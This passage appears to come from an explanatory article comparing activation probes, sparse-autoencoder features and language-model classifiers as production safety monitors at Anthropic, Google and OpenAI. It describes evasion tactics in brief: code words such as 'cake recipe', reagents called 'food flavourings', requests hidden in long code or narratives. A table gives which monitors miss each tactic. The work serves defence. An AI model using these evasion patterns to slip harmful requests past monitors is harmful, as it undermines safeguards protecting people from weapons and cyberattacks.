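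The stronger classifier receives a written instruction along with the prompt. The instruction warns that harmful content may be "disguised as fiction" or hidden behind code words, such as "cake recipe" for anthrax, and tells the classifier not to be overzealous. For one version of the probe, the main model also receives a question about harmful biological information after the prompt. The other probes have to learn these distinctions from labelled examples alone.

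### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic developed the design further for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The monitor judges the model's answer together with the user's request, because attackers had found ways to make answers look harmless on their own, for instance by having the model call chemical reagents "food flavourings".

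The first stage is a linear probe on activations from every layer. It scores each token, although the training labels apply to whole conversations, which may start harmlessly. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token $t$ and $\tau$ is 1. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore treat the opening as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless conversation, a single confident false alarm costs it a great deal.

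If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45. Keeping the probe's score helps because its errors overlap less with the classifier's than a second language model's errors would.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of it on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. This took about a fortieth of the computation that a single language-model classifier would need to read everything. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, as assumed earlier, at most a fifth of those flags could be correct. In 1,736 hours of trying to break the system, testers found one serious weakness but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

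In tests, the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A policy on harmful chemistry has to allow such requests, so the system probably relies heavily on its second stage to distinguish legitimate science from weapons research.

The first stage of OpenAI's monitor is a fast classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology, according to the GPT-5 system card quoted in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A dictionary's topic features could plausibly do the same, even if none of them distinguishes a harmful request from a legitimate one.

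Anthropic has since used a similar design against cyberattacks. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and sends flagged conversations to a language-model classifier. The rules allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. The request shows which of the two a user is asking about, but it often doesn't show whether the user is authorised to test a system.

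### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also studies cyberattacks, where harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive work. The results informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini, although the experiments used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The probe they selected applies a small neural network to each activation, calculates weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and takes the highest average. The table compares it with a simpler probe and with two language models given a written description of what to detect. "Long attacks" are harmful requests the researchers placed among large amounts of code. "Narrative attacks" are harmful requests that Gemini rewrote as part of a narrative.

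| Monitor | Harmless security questions flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Narrative attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% |

The linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks because averaging diluted their signal. The selected probe fixed this without training on long prompts, but it missed over 40% of the narrative attacks. Prompted language models missed fewer narrative attacks, although Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe.

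The error rates also depend on how the researchers weighted different mistakes. When they set the probes' thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as 10 times as bad as a missed attack and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They consider an occasional false alarm on such a question acceptable, so a monitor can be useful to Google even if it doesn't make the policy's distinction very precisely.

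In Google's two-stage design, the probe clears requests that score below one threshold and flags those that score above another, and a language model decides the cases in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash deciding about 8% of cases, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone. Kramár and colleagues also found that a combination could beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, however.

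Google's and Anthropic's papers mention SAE features only as related work. Neither paper tests them in its monitor, so the companies' choices don't show that SAE features would have done worse on their traffic.

### Features for inspection, probes for decisions

These cases suggest using probes and language-model classifiers to decide which requests to flag, and using features to help people find errors in the training data and understand why a request was flagged.

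Features have already exposed accidental patterns in labelled prompts, which is fairly good evidence that they are useful for checking data. Using them to explain alarms is more speculative. Because a linear probe's score on a reconstruction is a sum over features, an analyst could list the features that contributed most. The analyst would then have reason to doubt an alarm that came mainly from a pathogen's name and not from any sign of instructions. But the list would leave out whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it could run to hundreds of features.

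Probes may also be easier to maintain. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and found they ranked requests about as well on later versions of those models, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. A company would still have to reset the threshold for its own traffic. If it used a new dictionary instead, it would have to find and test the relevant features again.

The compute required is a weaker argument against using features for decisions. By my estimate from its dimensions, Rakuten's encoder needs about 270 million operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives figures of about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model and about 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Features therefore need far more compute than a probe but much less than a small language model. A classifier that needs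 only 1,000 of the features could compute just those, using about 8 million operations per token.

Rakuten's monitor and an experiment at OpenAI are both evidence against a strict division. Rakuten's monitor uses features to make its decisions. In the OpenAI experiment, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained a dictionary of about 512,000 features on GPT-4o and used it to detect harassment and violence in passages that experts had labelled. Classifiers that used each feature's highest value in a passage beat linear probes on the last token's raw activations. For harassment, ten features gave competitive results when training data was plentiful, which is evidence that a small set can capture a real moderation category.

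The comparison favoured features somewhat, because the linear probe used only the last token and the researchers did not test attention probes. The feature classifiers transferred worse than the probes in two of four tests with new languages or conversation formats. With more computation, asking the model about the passage and then probing its last token gave comparable accuracy with fewer labelled examples. A much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded the best of these methods.

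Goodfire argues for features over a fine-tuned model partly because a company that already runs a small model and a dictionary can add classifiers for new rules at little cost and without changing the existing ones. However, probes on the same model's raw activations also have this advantage, and they don't require training a dictionary.
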